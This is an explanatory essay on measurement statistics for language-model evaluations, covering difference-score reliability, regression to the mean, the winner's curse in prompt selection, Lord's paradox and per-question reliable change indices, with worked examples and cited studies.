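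None of this helps much when the groups differed from the start for reasons other than chance. Cronbach and Furby doubt that any adjustment can make such a comparison fair. Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, is more hopeful about plain differences here: in simulations that he ran with a colleague, they gave suitably cautious tests of whether a treatment had changed an existing gap between groups, while the analysis of covariance raised too many false alarms. (This is the setting of a puzzle known as Lord's paradox.)

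#### Errors that the two tests share

The formula for the difference assumed unrelated errors, but two measurements can share a source of error. Cronbach and Furby call observations linked if they come from the same sitting or the same observer, and independent if they don't. A strict examiner who marks both tests lowers both scores, and subtraction removes the effect of the strictness. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.6 with different examiners and at 0.7 with the same one. The true gains have a variance of 40 in both cases, but with the same examiner the observed gains have a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 70 = 60, and the reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

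Linking two measures can also distort the difference between them. If someone measures reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, a reader who hurries will score higher on speed and lower on comprehension, and subtracting one score from the other exaggerates both effects.

#### Whether both scores measure the same thing

Any two scores on the same scale can be subtracted, even if they measure different things. Cronbach and Furby warn that performance before and after practice may draw on different abilities, even if the task never changes. As an example, they cite Edwin Fleishman's studies of people practising physical coordination tasks. Scores in the first few trials correlated with measures of intellect, presumably because quick thinkers understood the instructions sooner. Later scores depended more on coordination.

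Cronbach and Furby conclude from the same correlations that intellect was negatively related to improvement in the later stage of learning, rather than unrelated to it. The quick thinkers had already worked out the task, so any later gain from understanding it better went to the slower ones. Two people could therefore each gain 10 points, one through better understanding and the other through better coordination.

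### When differences are reliable

In 1983, Rogosa and Willett published a short paper that used algebra and a worked example to dispute what Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that hardly anybody had measured the reliability of gains in real data. Critics had mostly put assumed numbers into formulas, and Williams and Zimmerman think they chose values unfavourable to gain scores.

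The assumption of equal variances is an example. When two tests are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if they also have equal spread. Write s for the standard deviation of the first test divided by that of the second, and R₁ and R₂ for the two reliabilities. Then

reliability of the difference = (s²R₁ + R₂ − 2sr) ÷ (s² + 1 − 2sr)

If pupils know almost nothing before the lessons, their first scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale, and the lessons spread them out. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, their correlation is 0.6, and the first scores are half as spread out as the second (s = 0.5), the difference has a reliability of 0.4 ÷ 0.65, or 0.62. With equal spread, it would be 0.50. Williams and Zimmerman expect unequal spread whenever a treatment has a strong effect and affects some people more than others.

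They also object to the way textbooks show what happens when tests improve. The usual tables raise the reliability of the tests and hold the correlation between them fixed. But error hides part of the relationship between two tests, so more reliable tests will also correlate more highly. It makes more sense to hold fixed the correlation c between the true scores. For two tests with equal variance and a common reliability R,

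reliability of the difference = R(1 − c) ÷ (1 − Rc)

If the true scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.2, raising the reliability of each test from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from about 0.25 to 0.70. *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power* (Zimmerman and Zumbo, 2015) shows that the difference can be more reliable than either test if the true scores correlate negatively. For example, if each test has a reliability of 0.50 and the true scores have a correlation of −0.6, the difference has a reliability of 0.62.

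The same formula also shows the limits of the defence. If true scores on the two tests correlate at 0.9, which is quite plausible when people take the same test twice, even tests with a reliability of 0.9 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.47. Williams and Zimmerman concede that many gain scores are unreliable, but argue that the equations alone don't settle the matter. It depends on how much the true gains vary from case to case, compared with the error. The differences can be reliable if a treatment helps some people a lot and others not at all, but not if it helps everyone about equally.

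### A precise average from unreliable gains

Equal gains make difference scores less reliable, but they also make a real effect easier to detect. Overall and Woodward (1975) argue in *Unreliability of difference scores* that statistical power, the chance that a test detects such an effect, is greatest when the difference scores have a reliability of zero.

Suppose the class has 100 pupils who gained 5 points on average. In the original example, the observed gains had a variance of 80, with 40 from real variation and 40 from error. The standard error of the average gain, which is its typical sampling error, is √(80 ÷ 100), or 0.89 points. Now suppose that every pupil truly gained exactly 5 points. Only the 40 from error remains, so the reliability of the gains falls from 0.50 to zero, but the standard error of their average shrinks to √(40 ÷ 100), or 0.63 points. The gains can't show which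 pupil improved most, because all the pupils improved equally. The average gain is still about eight times its standard error.

Zimmerman and Zumbo explain the paradox by noting that reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while power depends on their sum. In one set of their calculations, the true scores on the two tests correlated at 0.6. When the error variance of each test stayed at 1 and the true variance rose from 0 to 1.8, the reliability of the difference rose from 0 to 0.42, but its total variance grew from 2.00 to 3.44, so power fell. When the true variance stayed at 1 and the error variance fell from 1.8 to 0, reliability rose from 0.18 to 1 and the total variance fell from 4.40 to 0.80, so power rose. Higher reliability can therefore come with more power or less, depending on whether it results from lower error variance or higher true variance.

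Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, call the zero-reliability result "statistical legerdemain" and give three reasons to give it little weight. First, the reliability of the original tests still affects power. In the class where everyone gained 5 points, doubling the error in both tests would raise the standard error back to 0.89, while the reliability of the gains stayed at zero. They also show that the reliability of a difference can be redefined so that power follows from it. Their most serious objection is that the statistical model behind the result rarely fits psychological data.

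Overall accepts that noisy tests do harm and says that he and Woodward wrote this in 1975. They used the extreme example of zero reliability to show that psychologists had no reason to abandon difference scores in tests of average effects. He rejects the new definition because it counts the treatment's effect as part of the true variation, so the same test's reliability would depend on which treatments were compared. In a second note, *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, Humphreys and Drasgow (1989) reply that the apparent contradiction came from loose language. By this stage both sides agreed that good measurements before and after help an experimenter detect an average gain, and that low reliability in the gains themselves need not prevent this.

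The dispute also cast doubt on the idea of reliability itself. Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questions whether it is relevant to measuring change at all. In her example, a perfectly precise instrument measures people who all change by the same amount, and the usual formula seems to give a reliability of zero. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, point out that with no error and no variation, the formula divides zero by zero. But with even the tiniest error the reliability really is zero, so they accept her point and extend it to single tests. If six people all have a true score of 100 and the errors are smaller than a billionth of a point, the reliability is zero even though the scores are almost exactly right.

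Psychologists still run into this problem. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) note that experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly every study, while people who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks individuals consistently. The Stroop slowdown had appeared in every attempt of a large replication project, but an effect that is about the same size in nearly everyone is a poor way to rank people. Hedge and colleagues admit that they had overlooked how directly the two meanings can conflict.

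### Questions in place of people

In a model evaluation, questions correspond to pupils, and the model's runs with and without added context correspond to the two tests. A question's true score is the model's success rate on it, which is p in the formula for changed verdicts, and the error is chance variation in individual runs.

Psychologists could seldom observe this error directly. A pupil who sits the same test twice remembers some of the questions and may be bored by the rest, so the second sitting isn't an independent repetition. A language model retains nothing from one run to the next unless someone has given it a lasting memory, so an experimenter can ask it the same question 20 times and see how much the results vary. Cronbach and Furby's definition of a true score relies on many independent observations, which are an idealization for people, but an experimenter can come close to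 collecting them from a model.

An invented test with 200 questions shows how much those runs can help. At baseline, the model has a 30% chance of answering each question in one half of the test correctly and a 70% chance for each question in the other half. The added context raises the success rate by 20 points on half of the questions in each group and has no effect on the rest, so the average true gain is 10 points. For a question with true success rate p, the error variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs. Averaging this over the questions and adding the two conditions gives the measured gains an error variance of 0.40 divided by the number of runs per condition, while the true gains have a variance of 0.01.

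| Runs per question in each condition | Reliability of the gains | Typical error in one question's gain | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 63 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 0.33 | 14 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0.71 | 6 points | 0.8 points |

With one run per condition, the gains on single questions are almost entirely noise, but the average gain is more than twice its standard error. With 20 runs, the average gain is beyond reasonable doubt, but the error in any one question's gain is still nearly as large as the 20-point effect the experimenter hopes to find. If the context had raised the score on every question by 10 points, the reliability of the single-question gains at 20 runs would be zero, and the standard error of the average would be slightly smaller, at 1.0 points.

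Cronbach and Furby's criticism therefore weighs heavily on a claim that context improved this answer or that one, and much less on a claim about the average. They say so themselves for experiments with a single group. If one estimated each person's true gain with the best available formula and then averaged the estimates, one would arrive back at the plain difference between the two average scores. For a model tested on the same questions with and without the context, that difference is simply the net gain. (It still includes whatever a placebo context would have done.)

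Claims about kinds of questions fall somewhere in between. An experimenter might test whether context helps more on long questions than on short ones by correlating each question's gain with its length. Error in the gains shrinks the observed correlation in proportion to the square root of their reliability. With 20 runs in the example, a true correlation of 0.50 would show up as about 0.29. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) show that differences between groups shrink in the same way when expressed in standard deviations, and they quote several studies that wrongly assumed otherwise. For groups fixed in advance, such as chemistry and history questions, the gap in percentage points stays correct on average, but the noise makes it harder to detect.

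Real changes can also be reliable without being improvements. Cronbach and Furby define the reliability of a difference as its correlation with a second, independently observed difference. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between random halves of their gibberish runs, which is very close to this measure. That would be decent reliability for a gain score, yet the gibberish barely changed most average scores. Overall and Woodward describe the reverse case, in which everyone gains and the reliability is zero. High reliability shows that an addition affects different questions differently, which can happen even when the net gain is zero.

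What counts as error also depends on what the experimenter repeats. If a claim is meant to hold for any wording of a question, the choice of wording is another source of error, and rerunning an identical prompt can't reveal it. A model at temperature 0 may give the same answer to one exact prompt nearly every time, and its score may still have a large error once wording is counted. If both conditions use the same wording and the same grader, confusing wording or an overly strict grader affects both scores, and the effect partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Testing several wordings then shows whether the gain depends on the one the experimenter chose.

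More runs can't resolve the objection that the two scores may measure different things. Without documents, a factual question tests what the model remembers from training, but with the right document in the prompt, it tests whether the model can find a sentence and copy out a name. A gain like the one in *CUE-R* is good enough for anyone who only wants right answers, but it doesn't show that the model became better at what the baseline measured. If the documents were removed, the score would presumably fall back to the baseline.

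Measurement errors also bias the average gain if somebody chooses the questions by their baseline results. These errors average zero over all the questions, but among those the model got wrong at baseline, bad luck is more common than good.

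## Why do the worst cases seem to improve whatever is done to them?

A model may get a question wrong because it can't answer it, or by chance on a question it usually gets right. If someone reruns the failed questions with nothing added, the model will still miss the ones it can't answer but will get most of the others right, so its score on the group improves. Flight instructors once told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that cadets usually flew better after a scolding for a bad manoeuvre and worse after praise for a good one. Kahneman realised that this would tend to happen whatever the instructors said. People who respond to a wrong answer by adding documents, or a stern instruction to be careful, can easily make the instructors' mistake of thinking that their response caused the improvement.

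### Tall parents and their children

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton, a scientist who studied heredity, explained it in the 1880s while studying people's heights. Very tall parents had children who were shorter than they were on average, and very tall children also had parents who were shorter than they were on average. The first pattern alone would suggest that height declines from one generation to the next, and the second that it increases.

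*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes the device Galton used to explain this. Balls fall through rows of pins into compartments halfway down, where they form a bell-shaped heap. When the balls in any compartment are released, they land on average directly below it. But most of the balls that end up far to the left at the bottom started nearer the centre, because many more balls started near the centre and drifted left than started at the far left and drifted right. In the same way, an extreme score more often comes from a fairly ordinary ability made more extreme by luck than from an even more extreme ability made less extreme by luck.

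If two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread, and r is the correlation between them,

expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

If the spreads differ, r must be multiplied by the ratio of the second scores' standard deviation to the first's. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5. Parents who are 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above the mean, can expect children of 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above it. The same calculation works in reverse, so children who are 71 inches tall, also one standard deviation above the mean, have parents who average 69.2 inches.

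The effect only requires the correlation between the two measurements to be below 1. It also appears from the second measurement back to the first, so the first can't be causing it. The spread doesn't shrink over time, because new extreme cases replace the old ones.

### A thousand questions and no help

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them correctly 90% of the time and the other 400 correctly 30% of the time, so its true accuracy is 66%. Somebody runs the whole test twice and adds nothing. These are the numbers to expect, give or take a dozen or so:

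| Questions | Wrong on run 1 | Of these, right on run 2 | Right on run 1 | Of these, wrong on run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at 90% | 60 | 54 | 540 | 54 |
| 400 at 30% | 280 | 84 | 120 | 84 |
| Total | 340 | 138 | 660 | 138 |

The second run "repairs" 138 of the 340 failures, or 41%. It also gets 138 of the 660 successes wrong, or 21%, so accuracy stays at 66%. Galton's formula gives the same 41% repair rate. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the two runs correlate at 0.385, so the expected second score of a failed question is 0.66 + 0.385 × (0 − 0.66), or 0.41.

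*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, objects that "because of regression" explains nothing by itself, and that the expected change depends on which group's mean one uses. That warning is fair here too, because the 41% success rate for failed questions on the next run is an average for this mixture. A failed question from the easier set has a 90% chance of success, and one from the harder set has a 30% chance. If the model always got the same questions right, the rate would be zero, and if every question had a 66% chance of success, it would be 66%. In this case, though, we know that the change happens because the model draws its words at random.

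Now suppose that somebody reruns only the 340 failures, this time with some useless added context. They would see 138 repairs and no breakages, since they never retested the successes. If they add the repairs to the original 660, they can report a rise from 66% to 79.8%, but a fresh run of all the questions with the context would score 66% again. (When a program can check the answers, as with code that has tests, trying again after a failure really does produce more right answers. The second attempt deserves the credit, though, and not the context.)

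Somebody who retests every question and sorts them by the first run would find that the context appeared to raise success by 41 points where the model had failed and lower it by 21 where it had succeeded. They could easily mistake this for evidence that context helps most where the model is weakest. Sorting by topic is safer, unless they then single out the worst topic. If the 1,000 questions fall into 50 equally difficult topics of 20, the worst topic on the first run will score about 47% by bad luck alone, and will probably return to about 66% on the second.

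#### Regression that more runs won't remove

Repeated runs reduce the luck in each question's score, but the lowest-scoring questions can still improve. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The following counts leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Llama 3 answered 454 questions correctly at most 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did clearly better on 163 of them and clearly worse on none. Llama 3 answered another 187 correctly at least 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did clearly worse on 105 of those and clearly better on none.

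Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle, partly because scores near zero have little room to fall and scores near 100% have little room to rise. Random error can't be the main cause, because the typical error in a question's score was about 6 points, while the scores of the questions analysed moved by 31 points on average. Most of the movement must have come from real differences between the versions, each of which had its own strengths and weaknesses. Regression occurs whenever two scores correlate imperfectly, whether because of luck or lasting differences.

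Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that adding gibberish also changes a model's success rate on particular questions in a repeatable way. If someone used 100 runs to find the questions a model does worst on, then put gibberish in front of them, some would probably improve. Rerunning those questions with nothing added wouldn't reveal that meaningless text can cause such improvements, but running them with a placebo context would.

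### Keeping the best of many prompts

Choosing prompts by their scores has the same effect as choosing questions by theirs. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of the oil company ARCO, which bid for drilling rights in government auctions. Where it won, it usually found less oil than its experts had predicted, because it tended to win when their estimate was too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the number of bidders grows. Likewise, if somebody tries 20 prompts on 50 questions and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt is probably better than most of the others, but luck has probably also raised its score more than theirs.

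Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large a gain the best prompt will appear to make when none of them is really better than the original:

apparent gain ≈ (σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of prompts tried, n is the number of questions, and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. In one test, SkillOpt, a program that repeatedly edits a sheet of instructions and keeps an edit if the score rises, made 20 attempts on 50 maths problems. With σ at 0.24, the formula predicts a gain of 8.3 points from luck alone. The formula overestimates for so few attempts, and a simulation in which no edit helped gave a median gain of 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0 points on the 50 problems, about what luck would produce, and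 0.4 points on 250 new problems.

GEPA, another program for rewriting prompts, also gained 6.0 points on the 100 problems used to choose its prompt. This was strong evidence of improvement because GEPA had tried only three candidates, whereas the same gain after 20 attempts was hardly any evidence. With three candidates, luck alone would have produced a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. On the new problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

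An apparent gain can be inflated by the original prompt's bad luck as well as the winner's good luck. In *SPLICE* (2026), the chosen prompt scored 59.9% on the questions used for choosing and the original scored 54.0%, an apparent gain of 5.9 points. On separate test questions they scored 56.3% and 56.2%, a gain of 0.1 points. If the test scores are taken as the truth, the winner's score during the search was 3.6 points too high and the original's was 2.2 points too low.

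The largest measurements come from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their main experiment, a model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, tested them on a fixed set of questions, kept the best one if it beat the current version, and repeated this for 20 rounds. When the set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. They also ran GEPA with 16 questions for choosing the prompt and got these average gains:

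| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School maths | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

These runs started from a basic prompt, which left plenty of room for improvement on the first task. People who already have a decent prompt may be worse off. Hu and Tang started a self-improvement loop from a competent instruction, using 16 questions. The loop's own scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, but the changes in accuracy on new questions were −2.2 points and zero.

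To work out how much of a winner's lead is real, they borrow a formula from animal breeding, where breeders want to know how much of a prize cow's advantage her calves will inherit:

expected true lead = reliability × measured lead

Galton's formula applies here too, with the lead measured from the candidates' average. Suppose the true effects of rewritten prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test has a typical error of 8 points, which is realistic for 16 questions. The reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 64), or 0.06, so a prompt that beat the average by 12 points is probably about 0.7 points better than average. With 256 questions, the error falls to 2 points and the reliability rises to 0.5, so a prompt with the same lead is probably about 6 points better.

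A prompt with an inflated score can still be a good choice. GEPA's real gain on sorting questions by type was about 19 points, regardless of how many questions it used to choose a prompt. A stricter rule that accepted a new prompt only if its advantage was statistically significant lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on that task, because it also rejected good prompts. The winner's curse also doesn't always account for most of the measured gain. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on the test, so about two thirds of the improvement remained.

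### Why gains fall as baselines rise

Cronbach and Furby objected that bad luck on a first test inflates the gain. Since it also lowers the baseline, this shared error makes gains and baselines correlate negatively. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, show that if two measurements have the same spread and nothing at all to do with each other, the first will correlate with the change at −0.71. If they correlate at r, the general formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* reduces, for equal spreads, to

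correlation of baseline with gain = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

For the 1,000 questions with nothing added, this comes to −0.55. Averaging 20 runs in each condition only brings it to −0.19, so a chart of gains against baselines will slope downwards even when the context does nothing.

Doctors have made this mistake with drugs for high blood pressure. Chiolero and colleagues recount that in many trials, blood pressure fell more in patients who started with higher pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for them. The relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

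Sometimes a treatment really does help the worst cases more. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* looks at drugs that prevent exercise from narrowing people's airways. The worse participants did on the placebo, the more the drug helped, with a slope of −0.691. Four studies had tested 45 participants on the placebo twice. Treating one placebo test as the baseline and the other as the "treatment" gave a slope of −0.153, so regression to the mean explained some of the pattern, but far from all of it.

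If the size of the error is known, a formula by the statistician Nils Blomqvist can remove its effect:

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) ÷ (1 − k)

where k is the share of the variance in baseline scores that comes from error. In the 1,000-question example, the observed slope is −0.615 and k is 0.615, so the corrected slope is zero, as it should be. For the asthma drugs, the correction only moves the slope from −0.691 to −0.653.

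### Separating luck from help

The simplest way to correct for selecting only failures is to rerun the same questions without the added context. Suppose the model gets 170 of the 340 failed questions right with the context. That looks like a 50% repair rate, but the model would have got about 138 right anyway, so the context accounts for only about 32 repairs, or 9 percentage points. This result covers only the failures. Testing the 660 successes as well would show how many right answers the context turns wrong.

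Another way is to use one batch of baseline runs to pick or sort the questions and a separate batch to calculate the gains. The luck that put a question in the "weak" group then doesn't affect its calculated gain. Chiolero and colleagues warn that two readings taken close together may share errors, which would leave some of the bias in place. They also note that sorting by a noisy measurement makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

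After a prompt is chosen for its score on one set of questions, it needs to be scored again on fresh ones. It may have won because the model happened to produce good answers in those runs, or because the prompt happens to suit those particular questions. More runs on the same questions would reveal luck in the answers but not a chance fit to the questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that fresh questions are needed even though the model learns nothing from the test, since the researcher's choice of prompt is enough to bias the score. If questions are scarce, the same set can be used for both choosing and scoring. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split a set of questions in two, use one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and average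 the results.

The original prompt needs a score on the fresh questions too, as the unlucky baseline in *SPLICE* shows. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, recommends measuring this score before the search begins. In that study, improvements of 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations repeatedly did not appear on 47 others. A small fresh set can still leave a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

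### Lord's paradox

All these remedies assume that the experimenter decides which questions get the addition. In 1967, Frederic Lord described what can go wrong when the groups already differ. He imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effect of its dining halls. Some students gain weight and some lose it, but the averages for men and for women stay the same. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another uses analysis of covariance to compare men and women who had the same weight in September, and finds that the men gained more.

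Both have done their sums correctly. Suppose women average 60 kg and men 75 kg, and the September and June weights correlate at 0.8 within each sex. A woman of 67.5 kg is heavy for a woman, so her expected weight in June is 66 kg. A man of 67.5 kg is light for a man, and his is 69 kg. Each regresses towards the mean of a different group, which produces a 3 kg difference between them:

difference after adjustment = (1 − r) × gap between the group averages

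Lord thought it absurd to conclude that the diet affected men more, and Shiffrin and colleagues agree. They point out that after swapping September and June, the same method shows that the women gained more. Other statisticians have defended the adjustment because it correctly describes what happens to men and women of equal weight. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* criticizes both methods. Sex affects initial weight, so adjusting for that weight removes part of the effect of sex, and subtracting it doesn't give a causal effect either. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* discusses the same conflict for yes-or-no results, such as right and wrong answers.

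The paradox disappears if the model answers every question both with and without the added context. Both groups then contain the same questions, so there is no gap between them to adjust for.

Regression to the mean becomes a problem again when people choose when to add context. Suppose developers attach useless documentation to the coding tasks that they know are hard. The model used to succeed on 40% of those tasks and 70% of the others, and old and new scores correlate at 0.5 within each group. Comparing the two groups' changes in success rate correctly shows no effect. But comparing tasks that had the same old score makes the documentation seem to lower success by 15 points, which is 0.5 times the 30-point gap between the groups.

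If people instead add context because an answer has just failed, comparing changes in success is misleading. Suppose users add useless context to a random half of the 340 failures in the earlier example, and the model then answers all 1,000 questions again. Success rises by 41 points on the questions with context and falls by 8 on the rest, so the context appears to help by 49 points. Comparing the failures that received context with those that didn't correctly shows no benefit.

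The right analysis therefore depends on whether people added context because a task was hard or because an attempt had just gone badly, and usage logs may not record the reason. Adjusting for baseline only if a test finds no significant difference between the groups' baselines isn't a safe solution. In Overall's simulations, this test did not protect against the false alarms from the analysis of covariance.

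## Can one tell which particular answers the context improved?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once without added context and once with it, and its score rises from 50% to 60%, with 300 answers going from wrong to right and 200 from right to wrong. Reading through the 300 may not show what the context is good for, because two very different situations can produce these figures. The context may fix 300 questions that the model always got wrong and spoil 200 that it always got right. Or it may raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60% on every question, in which case it helped equally with the 300 and the 200, and they differ only by chance.

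Doctors face the same problem. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, imagines a trial in which 50% of people with headaches are pain-free two hours after a placebo and 60% are after paracetamol. The trial would give this result whether paracetamol worked for everyone 60% of the time or for 60% of people every time. Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients each took a lower and a higher dose of a drug. Fourteen responded only to the higher dose, which makes sense, but eight responded only to the lower one. The most likely explanation is that a patient's response varies from one occasion to the next.

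To find out which patients benefit from a drug, researchers have to give each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once. *Response heterogeneity* notes that such trials are rare because they are long and expensive, and one treatment has to wear off before the next begins. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two of them. Repeating a test on a language model takes only computing time.

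### Two runs in each condition

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, asked a model the same 400 factual questions twice with documents from a small collection of web pages and twice with documents from a larger collection that included the small one. Answers based on different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers based on the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so about half of the apparent effect of changing the collection was noise.

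On 40 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and another both times with the larger one. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, it twice answered "unknown" with the small collection and twice gave the right name, Polly Walker, with the larger one. On another question, it answered *The Devastator* both times with the small collection and *The Executor*, a different ship, both times with the larger one.

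Some of these 40 may still be luck. If a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them with probability p in both conditions, then

chance of this pattern with no real change = 2p²(1 − p)²

This is 12.5% at p = 0.5 and 1.6% at p = 0.9. Two runs per condition are enough to estimate the noise across all 400 questions, but not to tell whether the context improved the answer to any particular one.

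### How far a score has to move

Clinical psychologists have a standard rule for deciding whether a single patient has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, complained that comparing average scores gave therapists no information about how much their clients' responses varied. They recommended a reliable change index:

index = (second score − first score) ÷ standard error of the difference

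The standard error of the difference is the typical size of the gap between two scores when nothing has changed. Jacobson and Truax calculate it as s√(2(1 − r)), where s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability of the test. In their example, s is 7.5 and r is 0.8, so the standard error is 4.74. A client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5, and dividing this 15-point rise by the standard error gives an index of 3.16. If nothing had changed and the errors followed a normal distribution, the index would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so they count the client as reliably changed.

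They also ask whether the client has recovered, for example by ending up closer to the average healthy person than to the average patient. In data from 30 couples in marital therapy, 33% recovered on one measure of marital satisfaction, 30% improved reliably without recovering, and 37% did neither. A model can also improve reliably and still often be wrong. If added context raises its success rate on a question from 10% to 60%, it still gets the question wrong 40% of the time.

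For a model, one can calculate the error from the number of runs. With n runs per condition, and success rates of p₀ at baseline and p₁ with context,

standard error of the difference = √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n )

With ten runs per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √0.05, or about 0.22. A question's success rate would have to change by 1.96 times as much, about 0.44, to count as reliably changed. Ten runs only give scores in steps of 0.1, so the number of right answers has to change by at least five, for example from three to eight.

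A 5% test also flags about 50 of every 1,000 questions whose success rate hasn't changed. (With ten runs and a true rate of 50% on every question, rounding the required difference up to five runs reduces this to about 41.) Suppose the context raises the success rate from 40% to 60% on 100 questions and has no effect on 900 others, which the model gets right half the time. The test will flag about 13 of the 100 as improved, along with about 19 of the 900. Most of the flagged questions therefore didn't improve, and the test misses 87 that did. Yet the average gain across all 1,000 questions is 2 points, almost three times its standard error of 0.7.

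Stricter thresholds remove the false alarms, but only very large changes pass them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 tests below about 5%, a question near 50% would have to move by nine runs out of ten. Milder corrections instead limit the share of false alarms among the flagged questions, but they can't detect gains that ten runs are too few to show. Even with the ordinary 5% test, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% four times out of five takes about 95 runs per condition.

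### Two thousand exam questions

Cacioli used this index to compare successive model versions, following a plan registered before data collection. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Two versions each of Llama and Qwen answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7.

To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split each question's ten runs into two random fives, correlated the success rates across questions, and corrected for the smaller number of runs. The results were 0.973 and 0.966 for the two Llama versions and 0.988 and 0.996 for the two Qwen versions. These figures show how consistently each model's scores separate easy questions from hard ones. (As with any difference score, the changes between versions can be much less reliable.)

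Cacioli then excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, since the index can't detect a change on them.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Standard error used for every question | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Questions excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Questions left | 952 | 652 |
| Of these, reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
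| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Reliably worsened | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The published figures for Llama are inconsistent. The shares in the table imply that 591 questions changed reliably, but elsewhere the paper gives 426, which is 44.7% of the remaining questions. The Qwen figures are consistent and imply 560 changes.

The exclusions greatly raise the share of questions that changed. Among the remaining Qwen questions, 85.9% changed reliably, compared with 28.0% of all 2,000. The share was bound to rise because the excluded questions are ones on which the model's results stayed the same, while a question that went from no right answers to six stays in. Cacioli reports both figures and says the higher one doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

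#### One standard error for every question

Cacioli used the same standard error for every question in a pair. For Llama, the threshold was 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, so a change of two runs out of ten counted as reliable, as it did for Qwen. But if a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right in both conditions, its two scores will differ by at least two runs about half the time. If the chance is 90%, they will differ that much about a quarter of the time.

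The standard error is so small because it averages over all 2,000 questions, most of which the models always got right or always got wrong. Those questions don't vary between runs, which pulls the average down. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes the same weakness in clinical use, where a constant standard error is too strict at the ends of the scale and too lenient in the middle. Cacioli reports that letting the error vary with difficulty flagged even more questions, and concludes that the main analysis was cautious. But by the same arithmetic, the main analysis was too lenient for questions in the middle of the scale.

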